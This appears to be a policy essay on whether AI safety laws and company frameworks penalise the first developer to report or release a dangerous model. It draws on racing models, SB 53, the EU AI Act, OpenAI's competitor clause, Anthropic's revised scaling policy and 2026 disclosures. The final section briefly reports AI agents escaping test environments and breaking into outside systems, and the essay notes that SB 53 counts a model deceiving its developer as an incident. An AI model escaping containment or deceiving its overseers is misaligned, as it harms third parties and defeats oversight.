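The stronger argument depends largely on whether developers are rushing to be first or delaying. Choi and colleagues show how either can happen. They begin with a single developer that can release a new model now or one period later. A safe model earns a profit of 1 in each period. An unsafe model causes a disaster as soon as the developer releases it, and the damages the developer pays may cover only part of the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe and that the damages are 1. The expected first-period return from releasing it now is then 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2.

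The developer may still want to release the model, because release shows whether it is safe. The developer can then keep selling a safe model or withdraw an unsafe one. Alternatively, it can spend the first period on tests, which never flag a safe model as unsafe but miss some unsafe ones. If the two periods count equally and the tests catch fewer than half of unsafe models, the tests don't change a lone developer's decision, which is either to release immediately or never to release.

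Choi and colleagues then add an identical second developer. Because developers use similar methods, the two models may share flaws, so a disaster with one is evidence that the other is unsafe too. A developer that releases a safe model alone in the first period keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters.

If tests catch every unsafe model, an early release teaches nobody anything new, and the two developers would earn most in total by waiting. But each can gain by getting in first:

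gain from going first = probability that both models are safe × (market share the first developer keeps − ½)

This assumes that the two periods count equally. If the first developer keeps 90 per cent of the market, the gain is 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.064 when the two models' flaws are unrelated. It rises to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 when the models are always either both safe or both unsafe. Similarity raises the gain because a head start is only valuable against a rival with a safe model, and a developer whose own model is safe is more likely to face such a rival when the models are similar.

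Each developer weighs this gain against the early loss, which is 0.2 if it releases alone, or 0.1 each if both release and split the market. If the flaws are unrelated, the gain is smaller than either loss, so both developers wait. If the flaws are identical, the gain is between 0.1 and 0.2, so each developer waits if it expects the other to wait and releases if it expects the other to release. Choi and colleagues attribute both releasing to fear of missing out. If the gain were above 0.2, both would release early, whatever each expected the other to do.

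Imperfect tests add a reason to wait. If the models share all their flaws, the second developer can watch what happens to the first and enter only when it knows its own model is safe. The table applies Choi and colleagues' formulas to two such cases, both with a 60 per cent risk. Profits are each developer's expected total over the two periods.

| | Large head start, good tests | Small head start, weaker tests |
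|---|---|---|
| Market share the first developer keeps | 90% | 60% |
| Unsafe models that tests catch | 90% | 75% |
| Profit if both release early | 0.10 each | 0.10 each |
| Profit if only one releases early | 0.16 for the first, 0.04 for the second | 0.04 for the first, 0.16 for the second |
| Profit if both wait | 0.143 each | 0.069 each |

With a large head start, each developer does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release and earn 0.10 each. They would have earned 0.143 each if both had waited. With a small head start, each does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and earn 0.069 each, although they would have earned 0.10 each if both had released early.

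Across the wider range of conditions that Choi and colleagues examine, a race is most likely when the risk is fairly low. As the risk rises, the main problem becomes that developers release early too rarely. At still higher risk, both developers wait, as they would if they were cooperating. A larger head start makes a race more likely, and greater similarity between the models tends to worsen whichever problem is present.

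### What a penalty does in each case

Choi and colleagues do not include a first-mover penalty, so what follows is an inference from their model. In the race, a penalty of more than 0.017 on a developer that releases alone removes its reason to get ahead of a waiting rival. The race may still continue, because two developers that release on the same day could both escape a penalty aimed at a single first developer, and neither wants to be left behind with 0.04. The penalty must exceed 0.06 and apply to every early release to make waiting the better choice in every case.

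Where developers already wait for one another, a penalty makes things worse. In the right-hand column, someone would have to pay a developer about 0.03 to release first, and any penalty would be added to that sum. If the tests catch only 65 per cent of unsafe models, waiting is worth just 0.027 to each developer, so one still releases first to earn 0.04, and the other follows if the model proves safe. A penalty of 0.014 would stop the first developer from releasing, and their combined profit would drop from 0.20 to about 0.05.

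These losses fall on the companies, and the public's interests may differ. Choi and colleagues find that the public is best off when nobody releases early, if an unsafe model would do enough harm to society and the two periods count about equally. With the figures in the right-hand column, the harm is large enough once it exceeds about 1.2 times a safe model's combined value to its developer and customers in one period. A model that can attack well-defended networks could easily do that much harm, so a regulator has little reason to encourage its early release.

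But a regulator does want someone to test thoroughly, report a crossing and take the first set of safeguards through review. This work also produces information that rivals can use for free, without exposing the public to the AI. By analogy with the waiting case, each developer will tend to wait for another to take these steps, and a penalty on whoever goes first will strengthen that tendency. The theoretical model therefore supports a burden on early release more than on early reporting.

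Choi and colleagues would first set liability damages high enough to make a company weigh harm against benefit as society would. In their single-developer case, damages would equal the harm to society divided by the total benefit of a safe model, measured in units of the company's profit. They would then reduce the advantage of being first, for instance by supporting models that anyone can download, and encourage more varied approaches by giving academic researchers computing power and data. Where these measures are too weak, they see a case for directly regulating releases according to risk.

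Two of the model's assumptions limit how far the results apply to Alder. In the model, both developers are ready on the same day, so it describes a close race better than one with a 90-day lead. The model also allows a developer to end the harm by withdrawing its AI system, which is impossible once outsiders have downloaded a copy.

### When speed and safety compete for the same resources

The developers in that model choose when to release, but they cannot spend money on making their AI safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how much firms invest in safety when they are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or beyond human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk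 of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. The paper assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms devote more of those resources to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

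Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it lowers the risk when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. A fine could therefore make a small industry more dangerous, if developers respond by cutting safety work. A duty to spend money on safety would not have that effect, because it moves resources towards safety. This too is an inference, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues analyse limits on resources in general. The United States has five to ten frontier developers, and nobody can say whether that is above or below the number at which extra resources start to raise the risk.

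Their model also gives some support to binding a leader. If one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A legally required hold on Alder might serve as such a commitment. The other policies that can help in some conditions are mergers between competitors and a cautious public AGI project, which would offer a safer route and encourage private firms to take more care.

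Rivals slow down in response in the model, but this has not yet been tested in practice. Theoretical results conflict even on the effect of adding competitors. In Polborn's earlier model, recklessness is worst with two developers and declines as others join, because a small loosening of restrictions is then less likely to decide who wins. Polborn and two other economists found the opposite in 2026. The earlier model has no fixed pool of resources for firms to divide between speed and safety. A regulator should therefore not base the size of a penalty on the number of competitors.

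### A test for the size of the burden

A drafter can combine these arguments by comparing the net benefits of going first and second. The first developer's net benefit is the advantage of being first minus its losses from the rule and the rule's side effects. The second developer's is what it earns by following, including any savings from copying. Developers will rush if the net benefit of going first is far larger than that of going second, and wait if it is smaller.

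If a rule imposes the 60-day hold on Alder alone, going first preserves a lead worth $900 million, but the hold costs Alder $600 million. The full $600 million counts, not just the $420 million penalty, because Alder would avoid the hold entirely by waiting. If Alder's report also leads Birch to release 20 days sooner, Alder loses another $140 million. If Alder also spends $100 million on new safeguards that Birch can copy for $20 million, it falls another $80 million behind. After these three losses, going first is worth only $80 million more than going second. If the lead were 80 days instead of 90, going first would be worth $20 million less than going second, and Alder would do better to wait.

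The drafter should make this comparison separately for releasing and for reporting. Releasing first brings in customers, so a developer can carry an extra burden up to roughly the value of that advantage before it becomes better to wait. Almost any extra burden makes it better to report second, because reporting first brings in no customers. If a report starts the hold, the burden meant for the release also falls on the report, and the drafter needs another way to make reporting worthwhile.

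To make the comparison, a regulator would need to know:

- how many days separate the developers, counting models they use only in-house;
- what a day of lead earns, and how many customers stay once rivals arrive;
- whether the second developer will face the same duties, and how long its review will take;
- how much of the first developer's safety work rivals can reuse, and what it saves them;
- how often tests catch the danger before release, and whether the developers' models are likely to share flaws;
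- how much harm a model could do before its developer withdrew it, and whether withdrawal is possible at all;
- how careful the nearest rival is.

Estimating the lead deserves the most effort, because a ten-day difference was enough to reverse Alder's choice. The lead can also change with every release, so a burden that legislators base on one year's leads may be wrong by the next year.

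## Checking current AI laws and company policies for the penalty

A drafter can check an existing rule for a first-mover penalty by asking what event triggers each duty, whom it binds, how quickly they must act, what becomes public, and whether the second developer has a lighter burden than the first. Company policies impose more of this penalty than the main AI laws, which impose little because most of their duties depend on a developer's size or on how much computing power it uses.

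### Laws triggered by size and computing power

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists the main ones of these duties as publishing a safety framework and updating it every year, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and protecting whistleblowers. A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release.

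In the earlier example, neither Alder's crossing in March nor its testers' discovery in April creates a duty under SB 53. If Alder uses the model in-house, its next summary to the state of the risks of internal use, normally due every three months, should include the danger. The public learns of it from the release report in June. Birch will have to produce the same documents when it reaches the same stages, so the law gives Alder almost no reason to let Birch go first.

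New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern, and both take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that the New York law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Because the audits happen every year, they burden the first developer to cross a threshold no more than the others. They also make it more likely that someone outside the company will discover an unreported crossing.

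The European Union's AI Act sets its computing threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Alder would probably have notified the Commission long before its model could break into anything. The Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet these duties, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code.

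Computing power is a poor measure of danger, as critics of such thresholds often point out, but a developer knows how much it has used without running a dangerous-capability test. The developer therefore cannot avoid the duty by testing less.

### Duties that one developer sets off

Incident reporting does fall on one developer at a time. In California, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU Code sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A developer operating in both places will in practice have to meet the shortest deadline that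 applies.

Crossing a capability threshold is not in itself an incident under SB 53. The definition covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes about, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. Alder could therefore know in April that its model can attack well-defended networks and have no incident to report. The definition avoids penalising the first developer to make such a discovery, but it also deprives the state of an early warning.

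The deadlines for reporting incidents start when the developer discovers them, so a developer that monitors its models closely will have more to report than one that doesn't. California reduces this disadvantage by exempting incident reports from public-records requests and by publishing only anonymised, aggregated figures.

Confidentiality probably matters more than the fine. None of these laws requires a hold, so reporting hurts a developer mainly through what rivals and the public learn. In the earlier example, Birch's faster release cost Alder $140 million, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under the reporting condition, a fine of that size would make a public report worthwhile only if the regulator discovered more than 99 per cent of concealed incidents. If the report stays confidential and Birch learns nothing, Alder avoids most of the $140 million loss, and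 a small fine may be enough to make reporting worthwhile.

The EU's fines are much larger, at up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Alder's turnover were $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, and Alder would do better to report even if the regulator discovered only 19 per cent of concealed incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it uses that power.

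California's law can also create an individual trigger indirectly. A large developer must describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model reaches them, and the state can fine it for failing to follow that framework. If Alder promises a 60-day hold at a certain level and Birch promises only to "consider appropriate measures", the state can enforce a hold only against Alder. Clearer promises therefore carry more legal risk, which gives every company a reason to write vaguely.

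Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its statutory obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its EU Code framework. But the separation is incomplete, because the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's legal document has almost the same definition as the Critical threshold in its voluntary policy. The legal document also commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, so a finding that a model has reached that tier could have legal consequences for OpenAI that a rival with a different framework would avoid.

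### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

One part of the EU Code could require less of followers than of the first developer. A company that signs the Code can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. For example, it need not bring in independent outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report on the model. If Birch could use Alder's model as the reference, Birch could skip steps that Alder had to complete.

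The conditions make this unlikely. The new model can score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant tests, and it must have no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk. The company also needs enough visibility into the reference model, including its design, capabilities and safeguards, to know that its risks are acceptable. The Code presumes that a company has this visibility into its own models. Birch would seldom have it for a model that Alder keeps on its own servers, but might have it for a model that anyone can download and inspect.

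The relief therefore goes mainly to later models from the same company. Alder pays for the full process once and then pays less for a second model of similar ability, while Birch pays in full for its first model. This favors established developers over new entrants and does little to encourage any developer to wait for a rival to go first.

Followers have a better chance of lighter requirements under the Code's security rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), finds that the Code appears to let companies compare their models with downloadable ones when deciding how much protection against theft they need. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free. It is less clear whether companies may make the same comparison for safeguards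 against misuse. If they may, the first developer at a new level would need the full set of safeguards, while a later one could argue that the danger already existed.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

Competitor clauses make that argument explicit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce its safeguards in a category, such as cybersecurity, if another developer has a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then make the change only if:

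- it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

The wording covers a rival that develops such a model without releasing it, while OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases one. This matters because an unreleased model is much harder to verify.

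The first developer across a threshold cannot use a clause like this, because no rival has crossed yet. Suppose all three companies in the example have the same clause. Alder crosses first and installs every safeguard. Birch crosses next with weak ones, in breach of its own policy. Cedar crosses last and may install weaker safeguards than Alder did, as long as they are stronger than Birch's. Alder can also relax its safeguards once Birch has crossed, but it has already spent the time and money to build the full set. If Birch had matched Alder, Cedar would have had to do so too. The clause therefore creates a penalty for going first only when some developer fails to install the required safeguards.

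A less noticeable passage in the same policy has a similar effect. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from rivals' models that have crossed the threshold and public evidence of how those models are safeguarded. The three conditions apply when OpenAI adjusts its requirements, but the baseline passage does not repeat them. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore affect an ordinary release decision without OpenAI acknowledging it publicly.

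The clause is probably still in force. OpenAI added it in April 2025 and, in May 2026, called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed that the framework would change but did not mention the competitor clause. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applied the existing framework to a new model, Astra, and found that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

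That sequence also shows how hard it is to define what a threshold requires before a model reaches it. In its 2025 policy, OpenAI said it expected to update the policy before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, so OpenAI had to decide what the level required while it was already holding back parts of the model's development.

### Anthropic's move away from a promise to pause

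Anthropic once had the policy that exposed it most to a first-mover penalty. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. If Anthropic had crossed a threshold first without those safeguards, it would have had to stop while its rivals continued.

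The promise had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it broadened the exceptions, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

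Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, removed the pause commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it believes the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises on its own to maintain its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, report regularly on its models' risks, and publish nonbinding safety goals. The stronger measures are now recommendations for the industry. They include a "strong argument" that a model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model.

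As Williams and Freund point out, this reverses Anthropic's starting position. The company used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did less. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower any protections already in place.

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the commitment is the problem that a first-mover penalty creates. It argues that if it paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on what it expected to happen rather than responding to a particular rival.

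Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because a declaration would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. This is direct evidence, from a developer, of the pressure that theorists predict. Anthropic had a motive to stress the point because it was defending a decision to loosen its commitments, and admitting to an incentive is different from admitting to having acted on it. Its account is still better evidence than an outsider's prediction, since few outsiders can see the pressures on such decisions.

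### What Anthropic still promises about competitors

Appendix A of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, contains three commitments that depend on what rivals do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which are models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if the model could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons that probably include such automation.

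If Anthropic is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

If competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay if necessary. The commitment applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can show that its risks are contained, so one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it.

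If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match its performance, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so. This applies to models at any level.

Anthropic's commitment for a leader is a self-imposed first-mover penalty with a limit. Suppose Alder adopted it and considered any lead of 30 days or less insignificant. With a 90-day lead, Alder would delay for at most 60 days, at a cost of up to $600 million under the earlier assumptions. With a 30-day lead, it would not have to delay. The burden is therefore smaller in a close race, which is where an individual trigger most encourages developers to wait for one another.

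The drawback is that Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold. It must slow down only if it has clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which it will seldom have. A company that preferred not to delay could avoid looking for that evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often not know which situation applies and will have to use its best judgement.

The definition of a highly capable model has also changed since February. Version 3.0 defined it as a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, a model does not meet the speed-up test if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explains that steady progress would give less reason to expect a runaway acceleration, and it records the change openly. But the revision narrows the trigger, and a company that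 can change a threshold as its models approach it has less need to hide that they have crossed it. A regulator that relied on such thresholds would want the power to approve changes to them.

Anthropic has one duty that takes effect soon after a discovery. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly. The duty applies only once the company knows about the risks, and it requires publication, so it has both of the features that discourage a developer from looking for them. The burden is modest, however, because the company can keep using the model and redact sensitive details.

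### How six companies use rivals as a baseline

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 took competitors' models into account. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they examined, and the findings for the other companies describe their policies as of October 2025.

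OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all considered their rivals when deciding how strong their safeguards had to be. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September but kept the option of weaker security for a model no more capable than publicly available models that have less protection.

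Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made the comparison part of the threshold itself. Under Meta's policy, a model was critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model." Microsoft considered how much a model added to the tools already available, including downloadable models. Amazon asked whether a model gave attackers material help beyond existing research and tools, which might include rivals' models.

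A threshold that compares a model with those already available can favour followers more than OpenAI's clause does. Suppose Birch's model has exactly the same abilities as one Alder already sells. Under a literal reading of Meta's definition, Birch's model may never reach the critical level, because an attacker who can use Alder's model doesn't need Birch's. Birch would then have no adjustment to announce and no duty to keep its safeguards stronger than Alder's. Williams and colleagues caution that it is unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

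One reason to use rivals as a baseline is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, expensive safeguards on another may do little for public safety. Meeting a higher standard than competitors also takes more time and money, though none of the six frameworks gives this as a reason. OpenAI's version limits the damage by requiring proof, public disclosure and safeguards stronger than the rival's.

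Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after the company published it. Williams and colleagues make the most detailed case against such clauses. To relax its safeguards, a company has to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that following suit would not add meaningfully to the total risk. Companies struggle to assess abilities and safeguards even for their own models. A rival's marketing may exaggerate what its model can do, and some of its safeguards may be invisible from outside. Overestimating the rival's model and underestimating its safeguards both make it easier to justify relaxing safeguards, and so does commercial pressure.

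Whether the claim about total risk holds depends on the type of danger. For deliberate misuse, it holds only if attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing by using two models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. For accidents, harm increases as more people use poorly protected models. For loss of control, two models that each carry an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster together carry a chance of nearly 2 per cent.

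Small increases in risk also accumulate. If six developers in turn each accepted a 5 per cent rise in total risk as too small to matter, the total would rise by 34 per cent. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's does not prevent this. It stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the least careful developer still determines how far all the others may lower their safeguards.

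The critics are more persuasive about safeguards than about pauses. A company can keep good filters on its model without losing too much to a rival that has none, but it may lose its place among the leading developers if it pauses for a long time and no one else does. Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to Anthropic's revision but came to view it more favourably, partly for this reason. They had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever honour the pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in its policy and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to describe its contribution to the risk as small even when it wasn't.

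They still have several objections. A pause would have been a credible public signal of danger, and Anthropic will not attract the same attention by reporting high risk while defending a release. Other companies may cite Anthropic's change to weaken their own commitments without matching its new reports. Anthropic mostly judges its own progress, and it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval for the most capable models. If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. The company replies that it is working for industry-wide rules but cannot commit to follow such rules alone, and that there are not yet established organisations to carry out broader outside reviews.

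### The rules compared

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it places no legal duty on any developer. A company that finds the terms too demanding can stay out or leave, so the first developer has no guarantee that its rivals will carry the same burden.

The table compares the laws with the two company policies that set out their treatment of rivals in most detail.

| Rule | What triggers the duties | Who is bound | How fast | What becomes public | Does the second developer pay less? |
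|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Computing power and revenue; releases; incidents | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Frameworks and model reports; incident reports stay confidential | Only if its own framework promises less |
| New York RAISE Act | Size; incidents | Developers above $500 million in revenue | Incidents within 72 hours, from 2027 | Frameworks | No general discount |
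| Illinois SB 315 | Size; yearly audit | Large frontier developers | In effect from 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar to California and New York | No discount on audits |
| EU AI Act and Code | Computing power; releases; serious incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations; the Code binds only signatories | Notification within two weeks; incidents within 2 to 15 days under the Code | A list of covered models; some summaries of frameworks and model reports | Seldom, apart from security for models no more capable than downloadable ones |
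| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's finding that a model is High or Critical | OpenAI | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | Results for major releases; any use of the competitor clause | Yes, if a rival has crossed with weaker safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Anthropic's findings about its models, its lead and its rivals | Anthropic | Risk reports every 3 to 6 months; 30 days for a much riskier internal model | Redacted risk reports | Yes, for automated AI research, if the first developer has a clear lead |

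## Examining what happened to developers that disclosed first in 2026

In 2026 leading developers told outsiders that their models could do something dangerous or had already done it. In April Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic later told the US government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and both also disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. These three episodes are the closest thing to a record of how AI developers fare after disclosing. But a company that suffers after a disclosure may be suffering because of what it disclosed, in which case going second would have hurt it just as much.

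### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it off general sale. Quartz (2026) reported the company's claim that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose members use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers have a similar model. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and set prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The credits probably cost Anthropic less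 than their face value, which is based on the price customers pay rather than the cost of running the model.

The restriction lasted about two months. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the programme to about 150 more organisations and reported that the first 50 or so had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A week later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. It was a model of the same class as the restricted one, with safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. The release came 63 days after the April announcement, close to the 60-day hold in the Alder and Birch example.

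How quickly rivals caught up depends on the measure. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in April, and it did almost as well as Mythos Preview in the first evaluations on the practice network described earlier. If that counts as a match, Anthropic's lead was at most 23 days, and OpenAI had a comparable model out for at least 40 days before Fable 5 went on sale. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but found the practical gain in finding them unclear. The near match and the seven-month lead are compatible if both companies jumped ahead of the trend together, or if the first evaluations were too small to reveal a real gap between the models. Mythos Preview did score higher in a later evaluation. GPT-5.5 must have been well advanced before Anthropic's announcement on 7 April, so OpenAI was not responding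 to it.

In the invented example, Alder's lead was so short that a 60-day hold on Alder alone would have made it better off waiting for Birch. Anthropic's revenue shows no sign of similar harm. It grew by about 144 per cent in the second quarter, which included the entire restriction, and by another 47 per cent in the third, to $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. The restriction may still have slowed growth, since Anthropic had other models to sell throughout and revenue might have grown faster if Mythos Preview had been among them. The slower growth in the third quarter is hard to attribute to the restriction, because Fable 5 was on sale by then.

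Anthropic accepted this cost voluntarily. No law required a hold, and its own policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so the episode involved no first-mover penalty in the strict sense. A company that restricts a model by choice can also lift the restriction when the cost becomes too high, whereas Alder has to wait until its hold ends.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for existing users on the same day as Fable 5, but at some point afterwards had to withdraw it. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes an apology to customers for the disruption, followed by a notice that export controls no longer applied and that Anthropic had restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic's publicity about the model's hacking ability may have prompted the controls. Officials could equally have reached the same view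 from their own tests, in which case a company that publicised less would have faced the controls too.

Disclosing first also benefited Anthropic. The announcement publicized how capable its model was, and Glasswing gave some of the largest technology companies access to it. In June Amodei used the attention to call for binding rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance or of using fear as marketing. The marketing accusation helps explain why this disclosure did Anthropic little harm. A model that can hack can also find flaws that customers want to fix, so the warning also advertised the model. A developer whose tests revealed that its model deceives its operators would have no comparable selling point.

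OpenAI won some goodwill from the European Commission that Anthropic did not. By 11 May OpenAI was offering the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for finding software flaws, and a Commission spokesman publicly welcomed OpenAI's transparency. Talks with Anthropic about Mythos were at an earlier stage after four or five meetings, Sharecast News (2026) reported. OpenAI earned this goodwill by offering access, which a company can do whether or not it was the first to announce the danger.

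OpenAI later restricted a model of its own. When it announced on 1 September that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, it planned a broad release but limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). By then OpenAI could point to Glasswing as a precedent that customers and officials had accepted. A follower can learn this without having to test the reaction itself, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it relied on Anthropic's example.

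### The cryptographic weaknesses

Anthropic had already published cryptographic findings without much difficulty. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks Anthropic's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. Neither attack affected systems in use. The discoveries that OpenAI and Anthropic took to the government were more serious because they concern cryptography that protects the internet today.

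*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks began in the summer between AI developers and two US government bodies, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

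Accounts differ on what the government asked for in return. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the story relied on unnamed sources. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether every company complied. On 8 December, the NSA pushed back on the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Two accounts based on anonymous sources make some kind of request likely, but there may have been a misunderstanding about how firm it was.

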